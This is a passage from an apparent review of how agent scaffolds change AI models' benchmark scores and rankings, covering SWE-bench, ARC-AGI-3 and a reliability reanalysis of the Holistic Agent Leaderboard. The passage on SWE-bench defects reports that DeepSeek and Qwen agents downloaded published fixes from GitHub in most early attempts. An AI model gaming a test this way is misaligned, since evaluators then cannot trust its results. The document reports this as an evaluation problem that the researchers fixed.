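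### Does a closer stand-in rank better?

Almost all the reduction in score error from T0 to T4 comes from having some form of context management, and there is no trend from T1 to T4. Averaged over the four models and the three smaller windows, the error on SWE-bench is 21.1 points for T0 and between 2.2 and 2.8 for each of the other levels. On Terminal-Bench it is 8.7 points for T0 and between 3.0 and 3.8 for the others. Over the same windows, the two benchmarks together have three reversals for T0, two each for T1, T2 and T3, and one for T4, so the number of reversals doesn't fall steadily either.

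T0 improves steadily with a larger window. Its average error on SWE-bench falls from 41.0 points at 32k to 16.7 at 64k, 5.7 at 96k and 2.9 at 128k. But T1 to T3 get nearly all of their improvement between 32k and 64k. Their average error on Terminal-Bench is 5.1 points at 32k, 1.9 at 64k, and 3.2 at both 96k and 128k. The increase after 64k is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that a window larger than 64k made these agents better stand-ins. Across all five levels, only one pair of models is ranked in the wrong order at 64k, compared with seven at 32k. For T4, using the 64k window ranked all four models correctly on both benchmarks and cut the cost of running them on SWE-bench by 23%.

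On Terminal-Bench at 32k, the T0 agent ranked the models correctly even though its scores were off by 12.1 points on average. The T4 agent, which differs from the complete agent only in its window, had a smaller average error of 7.3 points but wrongly put Mistral first. With T0, which has no context management, Nemotron 550B and Mistral lost similar amounts, 16.9 and 15.7 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. With T4, Nemotron 550B lost 12.4 points and Mistral gained 5.6, a shift of 18 points against an original gap of 7.9. This doesn't make T0 the safer choice, because it ranked Nemotron 550B last on SWE-bench. An evaluator who had only the reduced agents' Terminal-Bench scores could not have known which benchmark to believe.

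### How far the count can be trusted

The share of correctly ranked pairs is high in large part because the chosen models' scores are far apart. With the complete agent on SWE-bench, Nemotron 120B scores 18.8 points above Nemotron 30B, and Nemotron 550B scores 21.8 points above Nemotron 120B. Few reductions change one model's score that much more than another's. Removing planning widened the gap between Nemotron 30B and Nemotron 120B by 14.2 points, but the order stayed the same because the change hurt Nemotron 30B, which was already last. If Nemotron 30B had led Nemotron 120B by 10 points with the complete agent, the same changes in score would have put it behind.

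Models with similar scores can keep their order, though. In Hu and colleagues' complete scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led Qwen3.7-Max by only 1.1 points on ProgramBench. It also led in the bare scaffold and in the versions that added only structured tools, only task-specific sub-agents or only context compression. Each addition moved both models' scores in the same direction, and the two changes differed by at most 1.5 points.

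Fan and colleagues removed either planning or the predefined tools, never both, and only from the agent with T4 and a 128k window. Their results therefore don't show how either removal would change the ranking in a 32k window, where a bash-only agent's shorter runs might be a bigger advantage.

The complete agent has the most components, but it isn't the best agent for every model, so it may not be the right baseline for the stripped agents. Nemotron 550B did best on SWE-bench with bash alone, at 69.4%, and Mistral's best result was 69.0%. If a developer chose the best scaffold for each model, the two systems would differ by two issues out of 500, and neither the complete agent's ranking nor the bash-only ranking would describe them well.

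## Minimal and vendor-built scaffolds on SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3

Anyone comparing models from several companies has to choose a scaffold to run them in. If every model runs in the same bare scaffold, score differences come from the models or from how well each one suits that scaffold. If each model runs in its developer's own product, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models or Codex CLI for OpenAI's, the test measures what customers use. This choice can change a model's score by tens of points, but published comparisons contain far fewer convincing cases in which it changes the models' ranking.

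### The bash-only loop

A common bare scaffold for coding is mini-SWE-agent, the hundred-line program mentioned earlier. Its only tool is bash. The model receives short instructions and a description of the bug, and replies with a bash command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model submits its work or the run reaches a limit.

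mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten or summarise the history, so a run ends if the history outgrows the model's context window. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on their 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, 11 runs ended this way. In Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding product, at most one did, because both compress the history. This affected the score less than one might expect, since the model failed most of those tasks in the other two scaffolds as well.

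The instructions and tool definitions take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and sent the growing history again at each step.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough to compare models. It recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. It warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the benchmark.

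### Scores and rankings on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures don't show whether the change affected which model ranked higher. If the same switch moved both scores by those full amounts, the gap between the models would change by 4 points if both scores moved in the same direction and by 26 if they moved in opposite directions.

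According to *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that, of the scaffolds they tried, Claude Opus 4.5 did best in OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in SWE-Agent. This is evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, but it again leaves open whether changing the scaffold reverses the models' ranking. Suppose Opus scored 75% in OpenHands and 72% in SWE-Agent, while Sonnet scored 66% and 70%. Opus would lead in both scaffolds even though the two models did best in different ones.

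*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores, which include a ranking reversal between mini-SWE-agent and the developers' own scaffolds.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 80.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 1.4 points in mini-SWE-agent but trails it by 3.8 in the developers' scaffolds. Guo and colleagues caution that the model versions, reasoning settings and number of retries don't always match. Such settings can matter as much as the gap between the two models. Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent with medium reasoning, 2.4 points lower than with extended reasoning. Something other than the scaffolds may therefore have reversed the order.

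Liu and Han controlled these conditions better. They ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks. The next table gives their success rates, averaged where a model ran twice. The figures for Opus 5.5 cover only the 391 tasks it completed in all three scaffolds.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
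| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |

All three scaffolds ranked the four models in the same order. Qwen3.8-27B's score changed the most, falling 8 to 9 points in OpenCode. A likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Of the 34 runs that OpenCode cut off this way, 33 failed. Even so, Qwen3.8-27B stayed ahead of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Anthropic's own product than in the other scaffolds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

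On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B last in every scaffold, but the order in between changed. In mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21 and 20 tasks in two runs, while HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 both times, while HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash therefore went from 10 percentage points behind HY4-Preview to 10 ahead. Based on how often reruns changed the outcome of these tasks, the standard deviation of that 20-point shift is about 5 points, so the reversal is probably real, even allowing for the many pairs of models that could have been compared. On the larger set, where most tasks are easier, the same change of scaffold changed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by less than 2 points.

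SWE-bench Verified has defects that no scaffold can fix. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because of flawed tests and contamination (models had seen some of the problems in training). A scaffold with web access can make contamination worse. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model.

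### Two scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves and watching what happens, so it has to remember what it has learned. The benchmark's two official scaffolds differ in how much they let the agent remember.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the Standard scaffold as provider-neutral and the adapter used for GPT-6 Astra as specific to OpenAI. Developers often hide a model's reasoning from users, so preserving it requires features of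 the developer's own service, which a provider-neutral scaffold doesn't use.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard scaffold, at a cost of about $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, for $18,817. The Standard run used maximum reasoning effort and the adapter run used a lower setting, so extra reasoning can't explain the improvement. Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting would have left little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping the rest of the conversation.

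OpenAI had earlier run a similar comparison on another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripled score to retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its history. Sol's official score in the Standard scaffold was 7.8%. If the starting score was about the same, Sol reached roughly 23%, far below Astra's score in either scaffold.

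Astra and Sol therefore keep their order. Sol's higher score comes from OpenAI's own test, not ARC Prize's, and comparing two OpenAI models can't show whether the adapter would reorder models from different companies. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Claude Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 result when Astra launched. The known effect is a 37-point gap between two scores for Astra, with no demonstrated reversal. A reversal would require a rival that beats 62.7% in the Standard scaffold but scores below Astra when both have an adapter.

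Comparing scores from different scaffolds can still mislead people about the size of a lead. The Next Web points out that many accounts, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points. When both models use the Standard scaffold, the difference is 55 points. The other 37 come from giving only Astra the adapter.

### How much the scaffold matters for stronger and weaker models

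*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark of 82 tasks based on the work of a research intern, such as noticing fabricated data in a submitted paper. Wang, Lv and colleagues ran several models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, Hermes Agent and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% in Claude Code, 64.6% in Hermes and 68.3% in mini-SWE-agent. The weaker MiniMax-M2.7 scored 56.1%, 58.1% and 56.8%, respectively. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 6.1 points for the stronger model and 2.0 for the weaker one. Wang, Lv and colleagues suggest that elaborate scaffolds restrict a very capable model, while a minimal one leaves it free to choose its own approach.

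The numbers are too small to establish this. If repeated runs change the outcome on 13% of tasks, as they did on Liu and Han's hard set, the best and worst of three runs in a single scaffold would typically differ by nearly 5 points on 82 tasks. A spread of 6.1 points is only slightly larger than that, and a spread of 2.0 points is smaller.

There is no good evidence for a general rule that scaffolds matter more as models improve, and some results suggest the opposite. Epoch AI considers scaffolds especially important for weaker models. On Liu and Han's larger task set, the scaffold changed Qwen3.8-27B's score by 9 points but Claude Opus 5.5's by only 2. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested small self-hosted coding agents and found differences of up to 44 points for the same model.

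Although its scores varied, Opus 4.7 came first in all three of Wang, Lv and colleagues' scaffolds. Any two of the scaffolds have four models in common, so there are 18 cases in which the same two models can be compared in two scaffolds. The order reversed in only two of these cases, both involving DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ranked below Qwen-3.6-Plus and MiniMax-M2.7 in Hermes but above them in mini-SWE-agent. The gaps are small enough that chance could explain both reversals.

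Scaffolds that produce similar scores can still differ in how many tokens they use per solved task, including tokens spent on failed attempts. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) reports results for two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
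| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 and 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 and 1,547,000 |

For either model, the scaffold changed the success rate by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Qwen led in all three scaffolds, so an evaluator who wanted only the order of the two models could have used any of them. Goose would apparently have used by far the fewest tokens.

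Part of the 40-fold difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes. They took Goose's figure from a single total that the scaffold reports, but added up prompt, output and cached tokens for the other two. Goose's total for Qwen averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is less than mini-SWE-agent's instructions alone. An agent that sends its instructions and history to the model on every turn would use far more. Liu and Han calculated costs from one price list per model and found smaller differences. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, and three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash.

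### The dispute over neutral scaffolds

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for a common scaffold. It tested 14 models on tasks such as coordinating office software and advising a simulated client, giving every model the same scaffold and tools, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. It criticises two other benchmarks for testing each model together with a full scaffold, which makes it impossible to attribute the score to the model. A company choosing a model for its own software has good reason to want to know how the model itself performs, because it won't be using the developer's scaffold. A common scaffold also prevents a developer from climbing a leaderboard by tuning its scaffold to the tasks.

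However, the same settings can affect models differently. Ye, Liu and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget. Raising it from low to high raised by 23.6 points the share of general tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7 points. In the main test, they gave each model the highest budget it offered. A low budget for every model would have been just as uniform, but it would have lowered Gemini's score much more than GPT-5.4's.

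Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on recordings from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. A bare bash loop would therefore disadvantage a model trained for a richer set of tools. Jarmak's objection to scoring agents in a form that nobody deploys applies here too. OpenAI can raise a similar objection to Astra's Standard score, because its customers can use the features that the Standard scaffold leaves out.

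But a developer's own product doesn't necessarily show its model at its best either. Guo and colleagues found that, on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents. For each model, the developer's scaffold scored lowest of those they compared. The higher scores may partly reflect tuning to the benchmark, and the entries don't all use the same settings. Still, a test in the official product measures the performance its users get, which can be well below what the model can achieve.

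An evaluator therefore has to decide which ranking they need before choosing a scaffold. Someone buying a finished coding product should compare products, even though the result won't show which company has the best model. A developer building a new agent learns more from comparing models on a common scaffold that resembles the planned one. A bare loop is a good substitute only if the models keep the same order once tools and context management are added.

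### Whether scaffolds matter more than models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, for leading models of comparable ability on long tasks, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. To test this, they ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no context compression, retries or checks. The improved scaffold added compression and retries, and the full scaffold also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

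| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model ranks first under each scaffold. There are three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds, and in six of the nine combinations, switching scaffolds reverses which model scores higher. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also calculated that the variance averaged 18.48 for a single model's scores across scaffolds and 2.37 for a single scaffold's scores across models, a ratio of 7.8.

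That ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were compared. The three models were chosen because their scores were close on a coding leaderboard, while the three scaffolds were chosen to differ. The variance between models was therefore bound to be small, and it may be mostly noise. Liu and Han's reruns changed the outcome on roughly 7 to 13% of tasks, depending on the task set. At those rates, three equally good models, each averaged over two runs of 100 tasks, would show an average variance of about 1.2 to 2.2 by chance. Since most gaps between the models are 3 points or less, chance could also account for many of the six reversals.

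The same calculation gives the opposite result for Liu and Han's four models on the larger task set. The variance is about 88 between models and 5 between scaffolds, so the models matter about 16 times as much. Those models differ widely in ability, so they fall outside Zhang, Xu and colleagues' claim, but the result shows that neither ratio holds for agents in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent test of which models are comparable, because the leaderboard scores they used to choose them also depend on scaffolds.

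Their evidence from public leaderboards has a similar weakness. They report that adding a search tool to a common scaffold raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. They also report that this reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gains that similar could reverse the order of two models only if their scores were within 0.1 points of each other. Either these two were nearly tied, or only one of them had the tool in the comparison.

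In Liu and Han's sample, the model also appears to matter more than the scaffold when results are compared task by task. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered no more outcomes at the median than a rerun did, while changing the model altered twice as many (26%).

The claim is more plausible when limited to models that are nearly equal, where a scaffold that suits one model better can decide which comes first, as it probably did for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview. Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every published score to come with a full description of the scaffold, and they accept either one fixed scaffold for all models or a design that varies both models and scaffolds. The smallest such design, two models in two scaffolds, is enough to detect a reversal between the models if the evaluator repeats the runs often enough to rule out chance.

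## How far model rankings carry across scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, maintained by a research group at Princeton University, has enough runs for a rough estimate of how often a change of scaffold reorders models in general. Running a few models in two or three scaffolds can reveal only individual reversals. Kapoor and colleagues built the leaderboard to test many models on nine benchmarks with the same infrastructure, usually in more than one scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 29,923 of its runs to separate the model's effect on its rank from the scaffold's.

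### Generic and specialist scaffolds

Three of the nine benchmarks involve searching or using the web (Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA). Three others involve scientific programming (CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench). SWE-bench Verified Mini is a 50-issue version of SWE-bench Verified, USACO consists of programming-contest problems, and τ-bench Airline simulates customer service. In each run, one model in one scaffold attempts one task and either passes or fails. The data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues count a model at two reasoning settings as two models.

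Eight of the benchmarks have runs both in HAL Generalist, a generic scaffold with the same tools and prompts on every benchmark, and in at least one other scaffold, usually a specialist one. CORE-Agent, for example, has prompts written for CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code. Online Mind2Web has two web-browsing scaffolds and no generic one. For most benchmarks, the data can therefore help show whether models tested in a general-purpose scaffold keep the order they would have in one built for the benchmark.

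Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models in specialist and generic scaffolds. The specialist scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, while the generic one cost less in 20 of the 24. These counts don't show whether the two kinds of scaffold rank the models differently.

### Splitting a score into its sources

Hardy and colleagues separate these effects with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists set out in 1972 for measuring human behaviour. Suppose several examiners mark the same students' essays. A strict examiner who takes five marks off everyone changes their marks but not their ranking. An examiner who dislikes long sentences takes marks off only some students, which can change the ranking. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from the students, from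 the examiners, and from particular combinations of the two.

On the leaderboard, models take the place of students and scaffolds the place of examiners. If we ignore tasks for a moment, a model's score in a scaffold is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + model-scaffold interaction

If the overall average is 50, a model that is 6 points better than average should score 46 in a scaffold that is 10 points worse than average. If it scores 49 instead, the extra 3 points are the interaction, because this model suits this scaffold unusually well. When two models run in the same scaffold, the scaffold effect cancels because both share it, but the interactions don't because each model has its own.

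Tasks work the same way. A hard task lowers every model's score without changing their order, but some models are better at some tasks than others. Each kind of effect has a variance, which measures how widely that effect ranges. V_M is the variance of the model effects, V_MA that of the model-scaffold interactions, and V_MT that of the model-task interactions. V_R is the remaining variance, including luck in a single run.

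In the pooled data from all nine benchmarks, models account for about 3% of the variation in whether a run succeeds. Differences in difficulty between tasks and between benchmarks account for about 60%, but these cancel out of model comparisons when every model attempts the same tasks. A reliable ranking requires the variance due to models, V_M, to be large compared with the interactions and the remaining noise.

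Hardy and colleagues estimate these variances in log-odds, where a success rate of 50% is 0 and one of 90% is about 2.2. Success rates bunch up near 0% and 100%, but effects measured in log-odds can add up without running into those limits. Because the variances are in log-odds, they describe published percentages only approximately.

### Why more tasks stop helping

Suppose an evaluator runs every model in the same n_a scaffolds on the same n_t tasks and ranks the models by their average scores. The reliability of that ranking is

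V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_t + V_MA/n_a + V_R/(n_t × n_a))

The numerator is the variation the evaluator wants to measure. The denominator is that variation plus each source of error divided by the number of times the evaluator has averaged over it. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would average over unlimited tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

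More tasks shrink the second and fourth terms in the denominator but don't affect V_MA/n_a. With unlimited tasks, reliability therefore rises only as far as

V_M / (V_M + V_MA/n_a)

In a hypothetical case where V_M and V_MA are both 1, the ceiling on reliability is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, with one scaffold and 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8, with four. If the effects are normally distributed, about 75% of model pairs are in the right order at a reliability of 0.5, and about 85% at 0.8.

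The same case shows how to divide a limited number of runs between tasks and scaffolds. Suppose V_MT is 2, V_R is 3.3, and the evaluator can run each model 100 times. Running 50 tasks in each of two scaffolds gives a reliability of 0.64, while running 100 tasks in one scaffold gives 0.49, and even a million tasks in that one scaffold would not reach 0.64.

The ceiling also depends on which models are compared. If a more varied group of models raised V_M from 1 to 4 while V_MA stayed at 1, the ceiling for one scaffold would be 0.8. This partly explains why Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who tested nearly equal models, and Liu and Han, who tested more varied ones, got opposite results on whether scaffolds matter more than models.

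### Reliability for systems and for models

Hardy and colleagues treat the interaction between model and scaffold as error only when they rank models. When they rank complete systems, they move the interaction and the scaffold effect into the numerator, because someone choosing a finished agent benefits from a model that suits its scaffold. The table gives their median estimates for each benchmark. The last column, calculated from the ceilings, shows what four scaffolds similar to those on the leaderboard would allow.

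| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Models, unlimited tasks, four scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.97 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.95 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.90 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.83 |
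| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.71 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.66 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.52 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.42 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. By the same conversion to pairs, the range for models corresponds to about 63% to about 87% of pairs in the right order. Reliability for models is lowest on Online Mind2Web, despite its 300 tasks, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45.

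With unlimited tasks, the reliability of the model ranking would rise by less than 0.01 on four of the nine benchmarks, and the largest gain would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Adding a second scaffold would usually raise reliability more. On GAIA, unlimited tasks would add 0.007 and a second scaffold about 0.16.

These comparisons depend on how many scaffolds the published figures assume. Hardy and colleagues say the figures reflect the leaderboard's actual coverage of two or three scaffolds per benchmark, but the figures appear to assume that an evaluator runs every model in a single scaffold, which is the usual practice. On GAIA, for instance, models account for 4.2% of the variation and the model-scaffold interaction for 7.9%. That gives a reliability ceiling of 0.35 with one scaffold and 0.52 with two, and the published ceiling is 0.325. The other benchmarks show the same pattern. Averaging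 over two scaffolds would give a more reliable ranking, though on Online Mind2Web it would take about 17 scaffolds to reach a reliability of 0.75.

The high reliability figures for systems also need checking, because they treat differences between scaffolds as signal, and two or three scaffolds are too few to estimate those differences well. Leaving out the scaffold effect lowers the reliability for systems on GAIA only from 0.99 to about 0.98. On AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks, reliability falls to about 0.87. Most of the gap in reliability between systems and models therefore comes from the interaction between model and scaffold.

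A scaffold that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change the ranking, but it can change whether a model passes a fixed mark, such as 60%. Hardy and colleagues calculated a stricter measure of reliability that counts such shared shifts as error. It was lower than the ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several.

### How well two scaffolds agree

An evaluator who wants to use one scaffold as a stand-in for another needs to know how closely the two rankings match. Hardy and colleagues call this inter-scaffold reliability. It is the expected correlation between models' scores in two scaffolds on the same tasks:

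(V_M + V_MT/n_t) / (V_M + V_MT/n_t + V_MA + V_R/n_t)

The model-task interaction now also appears in the numerator. If the tasks happen to favour one model, they favour it in both scaffolds, which makes the two rankings more alike.

The correlation was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947), and lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.151 (0.004 to 0.577). With normally distributed effects, these correlations mean that two scaffolds order about 82% of pairs of models the same way on CORE-Bench Hard (72% to 90%) and about 55% on Online Mind2Web (50% to 70%), compared with 50% by chance.

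The Online Mind2Web result fits the pattern described earlier, in which Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models in SeeAct. SeeAct works from screenshots, while Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library, so the two may draw on different model strengths. On CORE-Bench Hard, the specialist scaffold raised most models' scores but left their ranking mostly unchanged.

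These figures are all lower than the 93% of comparisons in which Fan and colleagues' reduced coding agents preserved the models' order. But those agents were variants of one scaffold and ran models with widely spaced scores, whereas the leaderboard's scaffolds came from different developers.

Scaffolds also affect which tasks a model solves. Hardy and colleagues put the probability that tasks interact more strongly with scaffolds than with models at 84%. A model could therefore score 40% in two scaffolds while solving noticeably different tasks. This distorts comparisons between models run in different scaffolds, especially on a short list of tasks, but not rankings of models that share a scaffold, because the scaffold makes the same tasks easier or harder for all of them.

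### Pooling the benchmarks

For people who want to know which model is the best agent overall, a model's unusual strength on one benchmark is another source of error, which evaluators can reduce by averaging over more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all nine benchmarks and estimated variances of roughly 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model-benchmark interactions and 0.13 for model-scaffold interactions. A further 0.30 came from combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold, such as a model that suits CORE-Agent only on CORE-Bench.

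With one benchmark, one scaffold and many tasks, these variances give a reliability of 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or about 0.47. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and 0.30 terms by nine, which raises the reliability to about 0.76. Hardy and colleagues estimate 0.44 and 0.75, with the same total number of tasks in both designs. They calculate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the full set.

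Spreading tasks over more benchmarks doesn't remove the general interaction between models and scaffolds. With one scaffold, the same variances give a ceiling of 0.61/(0.61 + 0.13), or 0.82, however many benchmarks are used. Running the existing nine benchmarks in four shared scaffolds would give about 0.90.

Pooling benchmarks also changes what the ranking measures. A company that wants a coding agent learns little from knowing which model is best on average across coding, web browsing and airline bookings. The order of the models differs between benchmarks. Kendall's tau between SWE-bench Verified Mini and AssistantBench is −0.40, so they order about 70% of model pairs in opposite ways. For most other pairs of benchmarks, tau is positive but below 0.5.

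Hardy and colleagues compared the pooled ranking with results from four outside benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the full SWE-bench Verified. Where an outside benchmark overlapped with one of the nine, they refitted the statistical model without the overlapping one. The average tau with the outside results was 0.79 for the pooled estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of each model's benchmark scores. The pooled estimates agreed better on all four benchmarks, which is encouraging because the plain average mixes scores from different scaffolds. But three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and chance could explain the improvement on any single benchmark.

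The pooled ranking also depends heavily on CORE-Bench Hard. Its tau with that benchmark's scores is 0.84, compared with 0.26 for AssistantBench and 0.34 for USACO. When Hardy and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time, removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the reliability most. They traced this mainly to the runs in CORE-Agent, which separated the models more clearly than any other combination of benchmark and scaffold. An evaluator who added eight benchmarks might gain much less from pooling if none were this informative.

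### Estimates from two or three scaffolds

Six of the nine benchmarks have two scaffolds and three have three. Two scaffolds give very little idea of how widely scaffolds vary in general. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. Running all 54 models in every scaffold available on each benchmark would give 1,134 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold. The data contain 287, about a quarter.

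Missing combinations matter most when few models ran in both scaffolds, because only those models show directly how model and scaffold interact. On Online Mind2Web, 10 of the 13 models ran in both. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Hardy and colleagues list 24 models but only 26 model-scaffold pairs, so only 2 models can have run in both. Kapoor and colleagues had compared 12 models across both scaffolds on the same benchmark, which suggests that the reanalysed data label some identical models differently in the two scaffolds. On USACO, 1 of 13 models ran in both.

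With so little overlap, the answer depends on the statistical method. Hardy and colleagues also estimated the variances with two conventional, non-Bayesian methods. On USACO, the linear method attributes 6% of the variation to models and none to the model-scaffold interaction, which would put the ceiling at 1. The logistic method attributes none to models and 10% to the interaction, which would put the ceiling at 0. The published ceiling of 0.377 lies between them and depends considerably on the assumptions of the Bayesian method. The lowest and highest ceilings in the table vary less with the method. The two conventional methods give 0.11 and 0.10 for Online Mind2Web, close to the published 0.153, and 0.86 and 0.92 for CORE-Bench Hard, close to the published 0.892.

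We can therefore be fairly confident that scaffolds reorder models much more on Online Mind2Web than on CORE-Bench Hard. How the benchmarks between these two rank is much less certain. For several benchmarks, the 95% interval for V_M includes zero, so the data are compatible with no lasting difference between the models. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffold estimates for individual benchmarks are weak.

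Leaked benchmark examples may also have affected the figure for τ-bench Airline. Kapoor and colleagues discarded one of its scaffolds after finding that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark, but Hardy and colleagues list that scaffold among the three they analysed. If the examples helped some models more than others, they would have inflated the interaction and lowered the estimated ceiling. The largest gain from unlimited tasks, 0.097, also comes from this benchmark.

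The scaffolds are also not a random sample of all scaffolds. Most of the pairs compare a generic scaffold with a specialist one, so the estimates apply mainly to that choice. Model rankings might match more closely between two similar commercial coding products. Liu and Han's larger SWE-bench comparison, where four models ranked in the same order under all three scaffolds, is consistent with this, although those models also had widely spaced scores.

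### Close ranks on other leaderboards

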